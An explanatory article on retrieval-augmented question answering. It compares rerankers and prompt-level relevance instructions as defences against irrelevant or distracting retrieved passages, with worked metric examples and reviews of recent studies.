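# Reranking and relevance instructions as defences against irrelevant retrieved text in question answering

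## Irrelevant passages, rerankers and relevance instructions

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions in which software searches a collection of documents for relevant text and adds it to a language model's prompt. The model then writes its answer from both the question and the retrieved text. Patrick Lewis and co-authors introduced the term in 2020. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, call RAG the default way to adapt a model to knowledge that its parameters do not hold, such as a client's files, a product catalogue or yesterday's news. Further training is often not an alternative because it requires access to the model's weights, which many providers do not release, and it can damage the model's existing abilities.

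Much of the text that a search retrieves does not contain the answer. Some of it is harmless, but some leads the model to a wrong answer. Developers have two simple defences. They can add a reranker, a second model that re-scores the retrieved passages so that only the best few reach the prompt. They can also add a relevance instruction, a sentence in the prompt telling the model to rely on relevant passages, to disregard the others, or to decline to answer if none helps.

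### Why the search returns text without the answer

Before anyone asks a question, a developer cuts the documents into passages short enough to search precisely and to fit into a prompt. In *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) cut the English Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) cut a 2019 copy into 27.5 million passages.

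For each question, a retriever, the fast first stage, picks candidates from this whole collection. Keyword retrievers, of which BM25 is the standard one, score passages higher when they share words with the question, so they fail on paraphrases. Karpukhin and colleagues give the example "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?", which a passage about the actor who played "the villain Sauron" answers without the words "bad guy". Dense retrievers avoid this problem by turning the question and every passage into vectors, which are lists of numbers (768 in Karpukhin and colleagues' retriever), so that texts with similar meanings end up close together. Many systems run both kinds and merge the two lists, because the two kinds fail on different questions.

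A retriever measures how closely a passage resembles the question, but a passage can resemble the question closely without answering it. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries with answers from Wikipedia, Karpukhin and colleagues' retriever had a passage with the answer in its top 5 for 65.2% of questions, in its top 20 for 78.4% and in its top 100 for 85.4%. Cuconasu and colleagues note that any real retriever is imperfect, so systems give the model several top-ranked passages. This raises the chance of including the right one, but it also lets in text that looks relevant and lacks the answer. Later retrievers do better but still face this trade-off.

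If exactly one passage in the collection answers the question and the system passes five to the model, four of them are irrelevant when the system finds that passage, and all five are when it doesn't. A retriever set to return its five best matches returns five even when the collection holds no answer.

In newer systems, which Tang and colleagues call agentic, the model decides whether to search, what to search for and when to stop, but each search can still return passages that don't contain the answer.

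### Relevant, distracting and random passages

Passages can be irrelevant in different ways. *The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) uses the example question "What movie has the song on the road again?", whose answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*.

A relevant passage contains or supports the correct answer. Here it is an extract from the Wikipedia article on Willie Nelson's song, including the detail that the executive producer of *Honeysuckle Rose* approached Nelson about writing the song. Researchers call a relevant passage the gold passage when a dataset marks it as the right one.

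A distracting passage resembles the question's subject but does not contain the answer. Amiraz and colleagues give two examples for this question. One, titled "Classic Songs in Films", describes the idea that the song first appeared in the 1980 film *Smokey and the Bandit II* as a popular misconception. The other lists different Nelson songs and the films they appear in.

A random passage is drawn from the collection without regard to the question. Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, obtain them by taking documents that their retriever found for a different question.

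Amiraz and colleagues gave Falcon-3-3B, a small model with about three billion parameters, the relevant passage followed by the passage about the misconception. It answered "Smokey and the Bandit II". When they replaced the misconception passage with the list of other Nelson songs, the model answered correctly. Their prompt asked for a concise answer based on the passages and gave no advice about irrelevant ones.

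This single case is weak evidence, and it is partly artificial because a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote the misconception passage on request. But ordinary retrieved text can have the same effect. In another example from the paper, Llama-3.2-3B was asked when the anime series *One Piece* first aired on Cartoon Network. It received a Wikipedia passage with the right date, April 2005, and then a second passage, retrieved from the same article, about a later run of newly dubbed episodes. It gave the date of the later run, 29 September 2007. Models also differ in how easily a given passage misleads them. Amiraz and colleagues measure this by the distracting effect, which is the probability that a model answers instead of declining as instructed when given only a passage that lacks the answer. For the misconception passage, the distracting effect was 1.00 for Falcon-3-3B, which often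 disregards the instruction to decline, and 0.04 for the much larger Llama-3.3-70B.

The two distractors about the song belong to different kinds, and Amiraz and colleagues distinguish four in all:

- A passage on a closely related topic, such as the birth date of Abraham Lincoln's son when the question is about Lincoln's own.
- A passage that sets the question in a hypothetical situation where the answer would be different.
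- A wrong answer under a negation.
- A wrong answer with a warning that it is uncertain.

A careful human reader would not fall for a wrong answer that the text itself marks as wrong. Falcon-3-3B did.

Studies draw the line between relevant and distracting passages in different places. Yeh and Li count a passage as relevant even if it supplies only one step of the reasoning that leads to the answer. Cuconasu and colleagues use a language model as judge and instruct it to class a passage as irrelevant if the reader would have to add outside knowledge. Karpukhin and colleagues require only that the passage contain a span of text that answers the question. The same list of results can therefore look better or worse depending on how the passages are labelled.

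The related term "hard negative" comes from the training of retrievers and rerankers, where it means an irrelevant passage that the ranking system rates as relevant. Many authors use it for distracting passages in general. Amiraz and colleagues point out that, strictly, a hard negative misleads the ranker, while a distracting passage misleads the model that writes the answer.

### How a reranker works

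A dense retriever owes its speed to work done in advance. It encodes the question and the passage separately and takes the dot product of the two vectors as the score:

sim(q, p) = E_Q(q) · E_P(p)

The network E_Q encodes questions, and the network E_P encodes passages. Because E_P doesn't take the question as input, a developer can compute the vectors of all 21 million passages once and store them. When a question arrives, the system encodes only the question and looks up the nearest stored vectors. This design is also a weakness, because a passage has the same vector whatever the question is. The vector for "Classic Songs in Films" presumably reflects a mixture of songs, films and Willie Nelson, which puts it near our question whether or not the passage contains the answer.

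A cross-encoder, the most common kind of reranker, takes the question and one passage together as a single input and outputs a relevance score for the pair. Every word of the question can interact with every word of the passage inside the network, so in principle the model can detect that a film title appears in a sentence denying any link with the song. Karpukhin and colleagues acknowledge that joint reading is more expressive, but they rule it out for the first stage because the scores can't be computed before the question arrives. A cross-encoder would need 21 million runs to answer a single query, but only 25 to rerank 25 candidates.

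The documentation of Sentence Transformers, an open-source library for such models, therefore recommends fetching about 100 candidates with separate encoding and rescoring only those with a cross-encoder. ColBERT uses a compromise between the two designs, called late interaction. It stores one vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) instead of one for the whole passage. It then finds the best match in the passage for each token of the question and adds up the scores of these matches. This captures more detail than a single vector does and takes far less computation than a cross-encoder.

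In a reranking stage, the candidate depth is how many passages the reranker scores, and the cut-off is how many of those go into the prompt. Cuconasu and colleagues used a depth of 25 and a cut-off of 5 or 10. They stopped at 10 because the lower-ranked passages were mostly irrelevant and adding them barely raised the chance of including a relevant one.

A reranker only reorders the candidate passages, and the cut-off then removes those ranked too low. Suppose that the relevant passage is ninth among 25 candidates and the cut-off is 5. Without a reranker, the model never receives that passage. If the reranker moves it to second place, it enters the prompt and another passage drops out. A reranker can also do harm, for example by moving a relevant passage from fourth place to seventh. It cannot recover a relevant passage that was ranked 26th, because that passage is not among the candidates.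 If the developer sends all 25 passages to the model, reranking changes the positions of the distracting passages but removes none of them.

Systems without a reranker also have a cut-off, so a fair test of a reranker keeps the number of passages fixed and changes only how they are chosen. Otherwise the test can't separate the benefit of a shorter prompt from the benefit of a better choice. With a fixed cut-off of 5, the model receives five passages even when none of the 25 candidates is useful. Some newer methods vary the number of passages from question to question, which Tang and colleagues call dynamic reranking.

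### Language models as rerankers

General-purpose language models can also rerank passages. *CAR* (2026) describes two methods that judge one passage at a time, as a cross-encoder does. In the simplest, the developer asks the model whether each passage is relevant, yes or no. In the other, each passage's score is the probability that the model assigns to the question given that passage. Pairwise methods have the model compare passages two at a time, so the computation grows with the square of the number of candidates. For example, 25 passages form 300 pairs.

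Listwise reranking puts many candidates into one prompt and asks the model to rank them all. RankGPT, the method from *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* (2023), numbers the passages and has the model reply with a ranking such as [2] > [3] > [1]. The passages get no individual scores, so a developer can keep the top five but cannot discard everything below a certain quality. When the candidates do not all fit into one prompt, RankGPT moves a sliding window from the back of the list to the front. With 25 candidates, a window of 10 and a step of 5, the model orders places 16 to 25, then 11 to 20, then 6 to 15, and finally 1 to 10, in four calls. Each window overlaps the next by five places, so the best five passages found so far move forward every time. If the model's judgements are consistent, the final top five are the true top five, even if one of them started in last place, but the order below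 them is less dependable.

Seeing several candidates together can also help a reranker interpret a passage that is unclear on its own. *Embedding-Based Context-Aware Reranker* (Yuan, Shabani and Liu, 2025) gives the example of a question about when Hull City won the 2016 Championship play-off final. The answer is in a passage that begins "This match of 2016 took place on 28 May" and contains neither the club's name nor the competition's. A cross-encoder given only this passage cannot identify the match. Splitting documents into short passages makes such cases common. The paper proposes a small reranker that processes the stored vectors of all the candidates together, along with information about which passages come from the same document.

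Reranking happens while the user waits, and both the delay and the expense grow with the number of candidates and the size of the reranking model. Listwise prompting of a large commercial model is among the slower and more expensive options. Systems commonly combine methods to save time and money. *RAGSmith* (2025) describes a cascade in which a cross-encoder narrows the field and a language model then reorders the short list.

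Whatever its architecture, a reranker learns from its training data what counts as a good passage. According to Yuan and colleagues, most rerankers are trained on MS MARCO, a passage-ranking dataset. Labels in such datasets mark whether a passage is relevant to the query. *CAR* notes that relevance and usefulness to the answering model are related but not equivalent. Standard training gives a reranker no signal about whether a passage in the prompt leads to a right or wrong answer. Exceptions include DynamicRAG, which uses the answering model's output as feedback for the reranker.

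### What relevance instructions ask for

A relevance instruction adds only a sentence or two to the prompt and needs no second model. The wordings in use fall into four types, which prompt the model to behave in rather different ways.

Some relevance instructions tell the model to look for relevant passages. The prompt in *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (2025), for example, includes the request to "examine each Wikipedia excerpt to identify passages relevant to the question". Others tell the model to disregard unhelpful passages, for example with "ignore any passage that does not help". *OptiSet* (2026) has similar wording, "Exclude a small amount of irrelevant or repetitive information", but there the model returns the numbers of the passages to keep, and a separate prompt produces the answer. The *OptiSet* instruction is therefore closer to listwise reranking than to a relevance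 instruction in the usual sense.

The other two families deal with the case where nothing in the prompt helps. A fallback instruction tells the model to answer from its own knowledge. For example, *Learning to Extract Rational Evidence via Reinforcement Learning for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) uses "If none of them work, please answer the question based on your knowledge." An abstention instruction tells the model not to answer. Amiraz and colleagues write "If none of the documents contain the answer, please respond with NO-RESPONSE" and also forbid the model to use its own knowledge. *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* has a variant with a longer response, in which the model briefly explains why each excerpt is insufficient.

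Experimenters often treat the four instructions as versions of one thing, but fallback and abstention can require opposite responses. Suppose all five passages about "On the Road Again" are distracting. A model that follows the fallback instruction will name the film if it remembers it and may guess if it does not. A model that follows the abstention instruction should decline whether or not it remembers the film. Which is better depends on whether the user would rather have an unsupported answer or none.

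Even a prompt without a relevance instruction affects how the model treats the passages. The plain wording with which Falcon-3-3B went wrong, "Answer the user question based on the passages below", directs the model to use the passages without allowing it to ignore any of them. The measured effect of a relevance instruction therefore depends partly on how strongly the comparison prompt encourages the model to use the passages.

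The main difference from reranking is that an instruction leaves every passage in the prompt. The model still processes the sentence about *Smokey and the Bandit II* and can still copy the film's title. The model that the text might mislead also has to judge which passages are relevant. To ignore the misconception passage, Falcon-3-3B would first have to recognise that a passage about the right song, in a film, in the right year, does not answer the question, which it failed to do. An instruction may prompt a more careful reading, but it supplies no new information about which passages are relevant.

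Keeping all the retrieved passages in the prompt does have one advantage. If a reranker wrongly ranks the only relevant passage below the cut-off, the answering model cannot use it. A model following a relevance instruction may also wrongly ignore a relevant passage, but the passage stays in the prompt, so rewording the instruction or using a stronger model might still fix the error.

### How researchers measure retrieval and answers

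Some measures depend only on the list of passages. Hit rate at k is the share of questions with at least one relevant passage among the top k. Karpukhin and colleagues call essentially the same measure top-k retrieval accuracy. Precision at k is the proportion of the top k passages that are relevant, averaged over the questions.

The third common measure, nDCG@10 (normalised discounted cumulative gain over the first ten results), takes the order into account. If passages are judged only as relevant or not, a relevant passage at rank r earns 1 / log2(r + 1) points, which is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second, 0.50 for third and 0.29 for tenth. The score is the sum of these points divided by the sum for a perfect order, so it lies between 0 and 1.

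Suppose a question has two relevant passages in the collection. The retriever puts them in third and eighth place, and the reranker moves them to first and fourth. The retriever's order scores 0.50 + 0.32 = 0.82 points, and the reranker's scores 1 + 0.43 = 1.43. A perfect order would score 1 + 0.63 = 1.63.

| | Ranks of the relevant passages | Hit in the top 5? | Precision at 5 | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
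| Retriever | 3 and 8 | yes | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| After reranking | 1 and 4 | yes | 0.40 | 0.88 |

The improvement leaves the hit rate unchanged but raises nDCG@10 substantially. The answering model may not do any better, since it had a relevant passage in its top five either way. All three measures also give a passage without the answer the same zero whether it is about airbags or about *Smokey and the Bandit II*, so a reranker can raise its nDCG@10 while the irrelevant passages that remain become more misleading.

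The other group of measures evaluates the answer. Exact match counts an answer as correct only if it matches the reference answer exactly, usually ignoring capitalization and punctuation. Contains-the-answer scoring, which Amiraz and colleagues use, is more lenient. It only requires the reference to appear somewhere in the reply, so "George Washington" is correct when the reference is "Washington". Four possible replies to the question about the song show how much the two measures can differ.

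| Reply | Exact match | Contains the answer | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeysuckle Rose | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Nelson wrote it for the film Honeysuckle Rose | 0 | 1 | yes |
| Smokey and the Bandit II, not Honeysuckle Rose | 0 | 1 | no |
| NO-RESPONSE | 0 | 0 | declined |
| Score | 25% | 75% | 50% |

Exact match marks a correct answer wrong if its wording differs from the reference, and contains-the-answer scoring accepts a wrong answer that mentions the right film. Neither method handles rephrasing. Cuconasu and colleagues use a language model to judge whether a reply such as "14 million residents" means the same as the reference, "14 million people".

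The last reply in the table matters most for relevance instructions, because both string measures score a refusal the same as a false answer. Adding an abstention instruction may therefore lower accuracy even though the system misinforms its users less often, and only a separate count of wrong answers and refusals would show this improvement. Tang and colleagues observe that a score based on the final answer alone also cannot distinguish evidence that the system retrieved and the model ignored from evidence that the system never retrieved. A reranker might help with missing evidence if the passage was among the candidates, but a relevance instruction might help only if the passage is already in the prompt.

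## What the two defences could achieve at best

Rerankers and relevance instructions act on different terms of the same sum. Divide the questions into those for which the prompt contains a relevant passage and those for which it does not. The share of correct answers is then

accuracy = h × a1 + (1 − h) × a0

where h is the hit rate at the system's cut-off, a1 is the accuracy when a relevant passage is present, and a0 is the accuracy when none is. a0 is usually above zero, because models remember many facts from training and some guesses are right.

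The figures in this table are invented.

| System | h | a1 | a0 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever alone | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 60% |
| With a reranker | 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 65% |
| With a reranker, but the other passages mislead more | 0.7 | 0.77 | 0.20 | 59.9% |
| No reranker, but a perfectly effective instruction | 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 65% |

The retriever alone gives an accuracy of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 60%. A reranker that raises h to 0.7 brings this to 65%. Ten points of hit rate add only five points of accuracy because the model would have answered some of the additional questions correctly anyway and still gets others wrong. Each point of hit rate adds a1 − a0 points of accuracy, here 0.5. But a reranker also changes which irrelevant passages fill the remaining places. If the new ones resemble the question more closely and mislead the model more often, a0 might fall to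 0.2 and a1 to 0.77, which would cancel the gain despite the higher hit rate.

The sum is exact for a system that already exists. Using it as a forecast assumes that the questions a reranker helps with are like those the retriever already handled, but they are probably harder. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) tested a 3-billion-parameter model on 200 questions without giving it any passages. It correctly answered 37.1% of the questions for which a search found a passage containing the answer, and 10.0% of the others. The measured gap between a1 and a0 therefore reflects both the benefit of the passage and the easiness of the questions, so a forecast based on it will tend to be too high.

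### The candidate list caps the reranker

A reranker only reorders its candidates, so it cannot raise the hit rate above that of the candidate list. Behind Karpukhin and colleagues' retriever, a flawless reranker with a cut-off of 5 would raise the hit rate from 65.2% by 13.2 points with 20 candidates and by 20.2 points with 100. At the invented exchange rate of 0.5 points of accuracy per point of hit rate, accuracy would rise by 6.6 and 10.1 points. Real rerankers would gain less because they make mistakes, and a better retriever would leave less room for improvement.

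*Practical RAG Evaluation* (2025) reports a reranker's score as a percentage of this limit, the score that a perfect reordering of the candidates would earn. With 50 candidates from one embedding model, the perfect order scored 0.86 on a measure of recall over the top ten, so a reranker that scored 0.80 would have had little room to improve.

The reranker's quality sets a second limit. *HyperRAG* (An, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) used rerankers to select a single passage for Llama-3.1-8B and varied the number of candidate passages. With 20 candidates instead of 5, the score on Natural Questions rose from 25.3 to 26.8 with a conventional cross-encoder and from 27.1 to 30.0 with a larger reranker built on the language model Gemma. The larger reranker gained more from the extra candidates, but its throughput fell by about three quarters.

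Experimenters often avoid the first limit by adding the right item to the candidates. *The Recall Ceiling of LLM Recommendation Reranking* (2026), a study of product recommendation, accepts this as a fair way to compare rerankers with one another but not as evidence of how well they would do in use. When the candidates came from actual retrieval, none of the language-model rerankers it tested beat collaborative filtering, an older method that recommends what similar users chose. The same caution applies to question-answering experiments that add the right passage to the candidates.

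If the collection cannot answer a question, h is zero at any depth and only a0 matters. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) argues for checking separately whether the passages are sufficient before the answering model runs, because that model cannot be relied on to notice when they are not.

### What an instruction can change

An instruction neither adds nor removes passages, so it does not change h. It can raise a1 by making the model less likely to copy from a distracting passage that appears alongside the relevant one. It can also raise or lower a0, depending on its wording.

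If an instruction made a model ignore every irrelevant passage, a1 would rise to the model's accuracy with only the relevant passage, and a0 to its accuracy with no passages. The last row of the invented table assumes these are 85% and 35%, and the resulting gain happens to match the reranker's. This is a rough ceiling, since a passage that lacks the full answer sometimes supplies part of it.

A fallback instruction is meant to reach that ceiling on a0, while an abstention instruction is meant to bring a0 to zero. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, compressed to run on an ordinary computer, with an instruction to answer only from the supplied context and otherwise to reply "Not enough information". With three true but off-topic passages, the model declined in all 147 runs. With no passages and permission to use its own knowledge, it answered 83.7% correctly. The instruction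 therefore worked as written, but it set a0 to zero on questions that the model could mostly answer. Accuracy under the instruction was also below 83.7% when retrieval ran normally, at 77.6%. Asked what team Kaepernick played for, the model named the San Francisco 49ers without passages and declined with them. The test had only 37 distinct questions, mostly about famous subjects, and the loss would be smaller where the model remembers less.

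Off-topic passages are easy to recognise, but the instruction can help with distracting ones only if the model can already tell that they lack the answer. Huq, Child and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Before Answering*, tested this in 16 models with 90 million to 32 billion parameters. They replaced the names in 2,391 questions and their documents with invented ones, so that the models could not answer from memory. They paired each question with three sets of five documents: one with the answer, one without it, and one with two contradictory answers. The prompts told the models to answer, refuse or report the conflict, as appropriate. Most models scored close to 0.33, the score expected from guessing, with all four prompts.

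The researchers then trained a simple classifier on each model's hidden states, the numbers that pass between its layers. On new questions, it identified the right category with an accuracy between 0.69 and 0.91. A classifier that used only the words of the question and documents scored 0.36, so wording alone does not explain the result. Most of these models' hidden states therefore contained information about whether the documents were sufficient, but the instructions did not get the models to use it. The smaller models tended to answer every question, and the larger ones that did follow the instruction often refused even when the documents contained the answer.

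The comparison somewhat favours the classifier, which learned from thousands of labelled examples. Replies were also limited to 64 tokens, except for gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model that was allowed 1,024. It achieved the best prompted score, 0.82, which equalled its classifier's. Part of the failure may therefore come from models having no room to reason. Four prompts are weak evidence for Huq and colleagues' conclusion that prompt engineering alone cannot fix these errors.

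Recognising irrelevant text may not be enough either. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found in *The Intrusion Pathway* that an unrelated sentence weakened a model's support for the correct answer even though the components that pick out answers largely avoided that sentence.

### Errors that remain when the passages suffice

Perfect retrieval would raise accuracy only to a1. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how far a1 falls below 100%. They call a context sufficient if a plausible answer follows from the information in it. For a question about Bob's birthplace, a text stating only that his mother was born in New York is not sufficient. It becomes sufficient if it adds that her name is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

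Human annotators applied this definition to 115 difficult questions with their contexts and judged 54.8% of the contexts sufficient. With sufficient context, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 84.1% of questions correctly, GPT-4o 82.5% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 85.7%. Gemini gave a wrong answer in 14.3% of these cases and rarely declined, while Claude was wrong in 3.2% and declined in 11.1%. When the context was insufficient, Gemini answered 9.6% correctly and 40.4% wrongly, and declined the rest. These models date from 2024, and with only 63 sufficient contexts one answer changes a score by 1.6 points, so the exact figures matter less than the fact that every model failed to answer some questions correctly despite having sufficient context.

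The prompt already contained a mild relevance instruction to use only the search results, with a warning that some "might be irrelevant". Some of the remaining errors came from questions that require several facts or some arithmetic, which neither defence addresses. Other errors arose because the source contradicted the reference answer, so a model that read the source correctly was marked wrong.

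Gemini 1.5 Pro was much better at judging passages than at acting on that judgement. When asked only whether a context was sufficient, and shown one worked example, it agreed with the annotators 93% of the time. Huq and colleagues found the same pattern inside their models. This pattern suggests that a separate judging step could achieve more than a sentence in the answering prompt. Joren and colleagues built such a step, which combines a smaller model's verdict on the context with the answering model's confidence and withholds the answer when the two together look poor. The proportion of correct answers among those it let through rose by 2–10%.

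They also used Gemini to label the contexts in three larger datasets. The table compares their results for Gemini 1.5 Pro with results for two smaller models. The Llama figures come from Amiraz and colleagues, who tested the model on a mixture of retrieved and deliberately distracting passages, and the Qwen figures come from Pandey. The last column is the exchange rate applied to ten points of hit rate.

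| Model and questions | a1 | a0 | Gain from ten points of hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, 115 hand-labelled questions | 84.1% | 9.6% | 7.5 points |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, FreshQA (recent facts) | 89.1% | 41.2% | 4.8 points |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, Musique (several steps) | 83.4% | 49.5% | 3.4 points |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, HotpotQA (one or more steps) | 67.5% | 49.4% | 1.8 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 56.7% | 12.8% | 4.4 points |
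| Qwen2.5-3B, 200 mixed questions | 27.1% | 3.8% | 2.3 points |

The same improvement in ranking would help four times as much on the hand-labelled questions as on HotpotQA. Memory explains much of the high a0 on HotpotQA, but some of its questions have yes or no answers, and some contexts supply one of the two facts needed, so the model has to recall only the other.

### Small models that fail with the answer in the prompt

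The row for Qwen2.5-3B comes from Pandey's study, the most pessimistic on the subject. Pandey asked whether small models can use retrieved text at all, and tested five models with 360 million to 8 billion parameters on 500 questions from Natural Questions and 500 from HotpotQA. The passages came from a collection of 500,000, about 2% of the English Wikipedia. Besides ordinary retrieval, the study included an oracle condition, which placed a passage containing the answer at the top of the list. The main results cover the four smaller models on the 756 questions for which such a passage existed.

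Pandey first ran each model without passages, then labelled the questions that model answered correctly as "known" and the rest as "unknown". Accuracy without retrieval is therefore 100% on known questions and 0% on unknown ones.

| | 360M | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of questions known | 1.3% | 9.0% | 13.6% | 18.5% |
| Unknown, dense retrieval | 0.0% | 4.6% | 6.2% | 8.0% |
| Unknown, oracle | 0.0% | 10.0% | 12.8% | 14.6% |
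| Known, dense retrieval | 0.0% | 36.0% | 46.4% | 48.8% |
| Known, oracle | 0.0% | 43.0% | 54.4% | 58.4% |

The net effect of retrieval is the gain on unknown questions minus the loss on known ones, each weighted by its share:

net = (share unknown × gain) − (share known × loss)

For the 7B model, the net effect of dense retrieval is 0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2 = 6.5 − 9.5 = −3.0 points. With oracle passages it is +4.2 points. On these figures, the model would do better without dense retrieval, and improving retrieval or reranking could add at most 7.2 points to the dense retrieval result.

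In a separate test on 200 questions, Pandey gave the 3B model dense retrieval with three prompts. The first told it to answer from the context. The second gave a fallback instruction, "Use context only if it helps; otherwise rely on your own knowledge." The third supplied the passages as reference material with no instruction about them. The passages contained the answer for 70 of the 200 questions.

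| Prompt | All 200 questions | Answer in the passages | Answer not in the passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from the context | 12.0% | 27.1% | 3.8% |
| Fallback instruction | 12.5% | 28.6% | 3.8% |
| No instruction | 9.0% | 18.6% | 3.8% |
| No retrieval | 19.5% | 37.1% | 10.0% |

The fallback instruction, which told the model it could rely on its own knowledge, led to one more correct answer than the instruction to use the context. It did not help on a0, where it should have helped most. The model answered 13 of the 130 questions correctly without passages and 5 with them, whichever prompt it had.

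Pandey concludes that small models are limited by how they use retrieved text, not by the quality of retrieval. Several features of the study probably make the models look worse than they are.

The known questions were selected because the model had answered them correctly once. Any change to the prompt, even a harmless rewording, would make the model get some of them wrong, and none can improve. A second run without passages but with different wording would have shown how much of the 51.2-point loss comes from this effect, but Pandey does not report one. The net figure does not have this problem because it is overall accuracy with retrieval minus overall accuracy without it.

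The oracle passages are a more serious weakness. Pandey found them by searching for the answer string. A random 2% sample of Wikipedia would include the article that originally answered a question about one time in fifty, yet 75.6% of the questions had an oracle passage, so most of these passages must come from other articles. Some will answer the question, but a passage can mention Andrew Lloyd Webber without saying that he wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera*. When asked who did, the 3B model replied that it could not tell from the context. Pandey counts this as a failure, but it may have been the right response to that passage. Joren and colleagues found that checking for the answer string agreed with human judgements of sufficiency in 81% of cases, but their contexts belonged to the questions. Pandey acknowledges that some matches may be incidental and reports that dropping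 the lowest-scoring 15% of oracle passages barely changed the results, but this would not help if most of the matches were poor.

Scoring by exact match lowers the figures further. Accepting correct answers inside longer replies would raise the 7B model's oracle score on unknown questions from 14.6% to about 21%. Pandey classifies 61% of all the 7B model's failures on oracle passages as text with no meaningful overlap with the passage, and 24% as refusals.

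The search was also weak. Pandey gives a hit rate at 5 of 16.3% for dense retrieval, which seems to be an average over three datasets. One of them, PopQA, had a hit rate of zero and was not part of the main results. The other two had rates of 28.2% and 20.8%, still far below the 65.2% that Karpukhin and colleagues reached with the whole of Wikipedia, so the −3.0 comes from a system that most developers would not deploy.

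Amiraz and colleagues report a much higher result for the same 7B model, Qwen-2.5-7B, which scored 82.4% with only a gold passage in the prompt. They tested known and unknown questions together, and doing the same for Pandey's oracle condition would raise its result from 14.6% to 22.7%. They also accepted any reply that contained the answer, which might add about six more points. That leaves a gap of about 50 points. The most likely explanation for most of it is the passage, since Amiraz and colleagues used the one that Natural Questions marks as containing the answer. Differences in the prompt and the compression of Pandey's models may account for some of the rest. HotpotQA does not explain the gap, because the 7B model did slightly better on it than on Natural Questions.

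Liu, Lin and Liu (2026), in *Tackling the Inherent Difficulty of Noise Filtering in RAG*, measured 53.6% for the same model on Natural Questions, even with three distracting passages mixed in with the gold ones. Pandey's 14.6% is therefore a poor estimate of a1 for a small model with a good passage. The finding that passages make a model miss some questions it would otherwise answer correctly is better supported.

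In *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026) compared Falcon3-10B's answers with and without retrieved passages on 3,600 questions from each of three datasets. Retrieval improved answers on average in all three, but made them worse for more than 30% of the HotpotQA questions. Deciding for each question whether to retrieve gave better answers than always retrieving. This avoids losses that a reranker cannot, because a reranker always passes some text to the model.

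### A proof about filtering, and how far it reaches

Liu and colleagues argue that filtering out irrelevant text is hard in principle. Their example is "Alice and Bob are running, Bob is exhausted. How does Bob feel?" To decide that "exhausted" matters, a model must connect it with "Bob" in the statement and with "Bob" and "feel" in the question. Transformers, the standard architecture of language models, relate words through attention. Attention compares tokens only two at a time, so relations among three or more have to be built up over several layers.

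A one-layer transformer provably cannot identify the relevant tokens in a text unless m × p × H is at least of the order of n × b / log log n. Here n is the length of the text in tokens, b the number of bits needed per token to judge relevance, m the size of the vector for each token, p the numerical precision and H the number of attention heads (parallel copies of the attention operation). The proof uses a known result from communication theory. If two people each hold a list of n bits, they must exchange at least n bits to be certain whether any position has a 1 in both lists. A one-layer network below the bound that could identify the relevant tokens would let them find out with fewer.

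This does not show that rerankers must fail. Rerankers have several layers, and Liu and colleagues offer only a conjecture about multi-layer models. They expect a model the size of Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, to be able to solve the problem in theory. The bound also grows with the length of the text, while a cross-encoder reads one short passage at a time.

Their other theorem concerns fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. Ideally, fine-tuning would cut attention to irrelevant tokens to zero and leave the balance among the relevant ones unchanged. Standard fine-tuning adds a correction to each attention score. To come within a fraction ε of the ideal, the corrections for the relevant tokens may differ from one another by no more than about ln(1/(1 − ε)), which is 0.05 for an ε of 5%. This is difficult to achieve while pushing the irrelevant tokens down. Standard fine-tuning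 still raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on Natural Questions from 52.4% to 65.7%, and their modified attention added only another two points. A relevance instruction does not change the model's weights, so the theorem does not apply to it.

One consequence of the argument does apply to prompts. Language models process text from left to right, so when the question follows the passages, the model encodes every passage before it reaches the question. Liu and colleagues moved the question to the front, which raised accuracy on Natural Questions from 46.7% to 52.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 56.3% to 61.2% for GPT-4o, but did not improve it for Qwen2.5-7B.

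## Ranking tests of rerankers

Rerankers work mainly by raising the hit rate. To measure this, researchers take questions with labelled passages, reorder the candidates with the reranker, and compare the new order with the retriever's. This ranking test doesn't involve an answering model, so one test can inform many systems, but it doesn't measure a1 or a0. A higher nDCG@10 may also leave the hit rate at the system's cut-off unchanged.

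### Gains that depend on the first stage

Rerankers can help most when the retriever is weak. *Decision Models as Rerankers* (2026) tests seven rerankers on long German documents. They include commercial services from Cohere and Voyage and the open model bge-reranker-v2-m3. The table gives nDCG@10 for each retriever alone and the range over the seven rerankers.

| Retriever | Alone | Reranked, documents cut to 1,024 tokens | Reranked, documents cut to 8,192 tokens |
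|---|---|---|---|
| mistral-embed | 0.257 | 0.307–0.324 | 0.342–0.364 |
| Qwen3 Embedding 8B | 0.550 | 0.447–0.505 | 0.592–0.664 |
| BM25, sample 1 | 0.564 | 0.389–0.513 | 0.584–0.670 |
| BM25, sample 2 | 0.655 | 0.455–0.558 | 0.664–0.721 |

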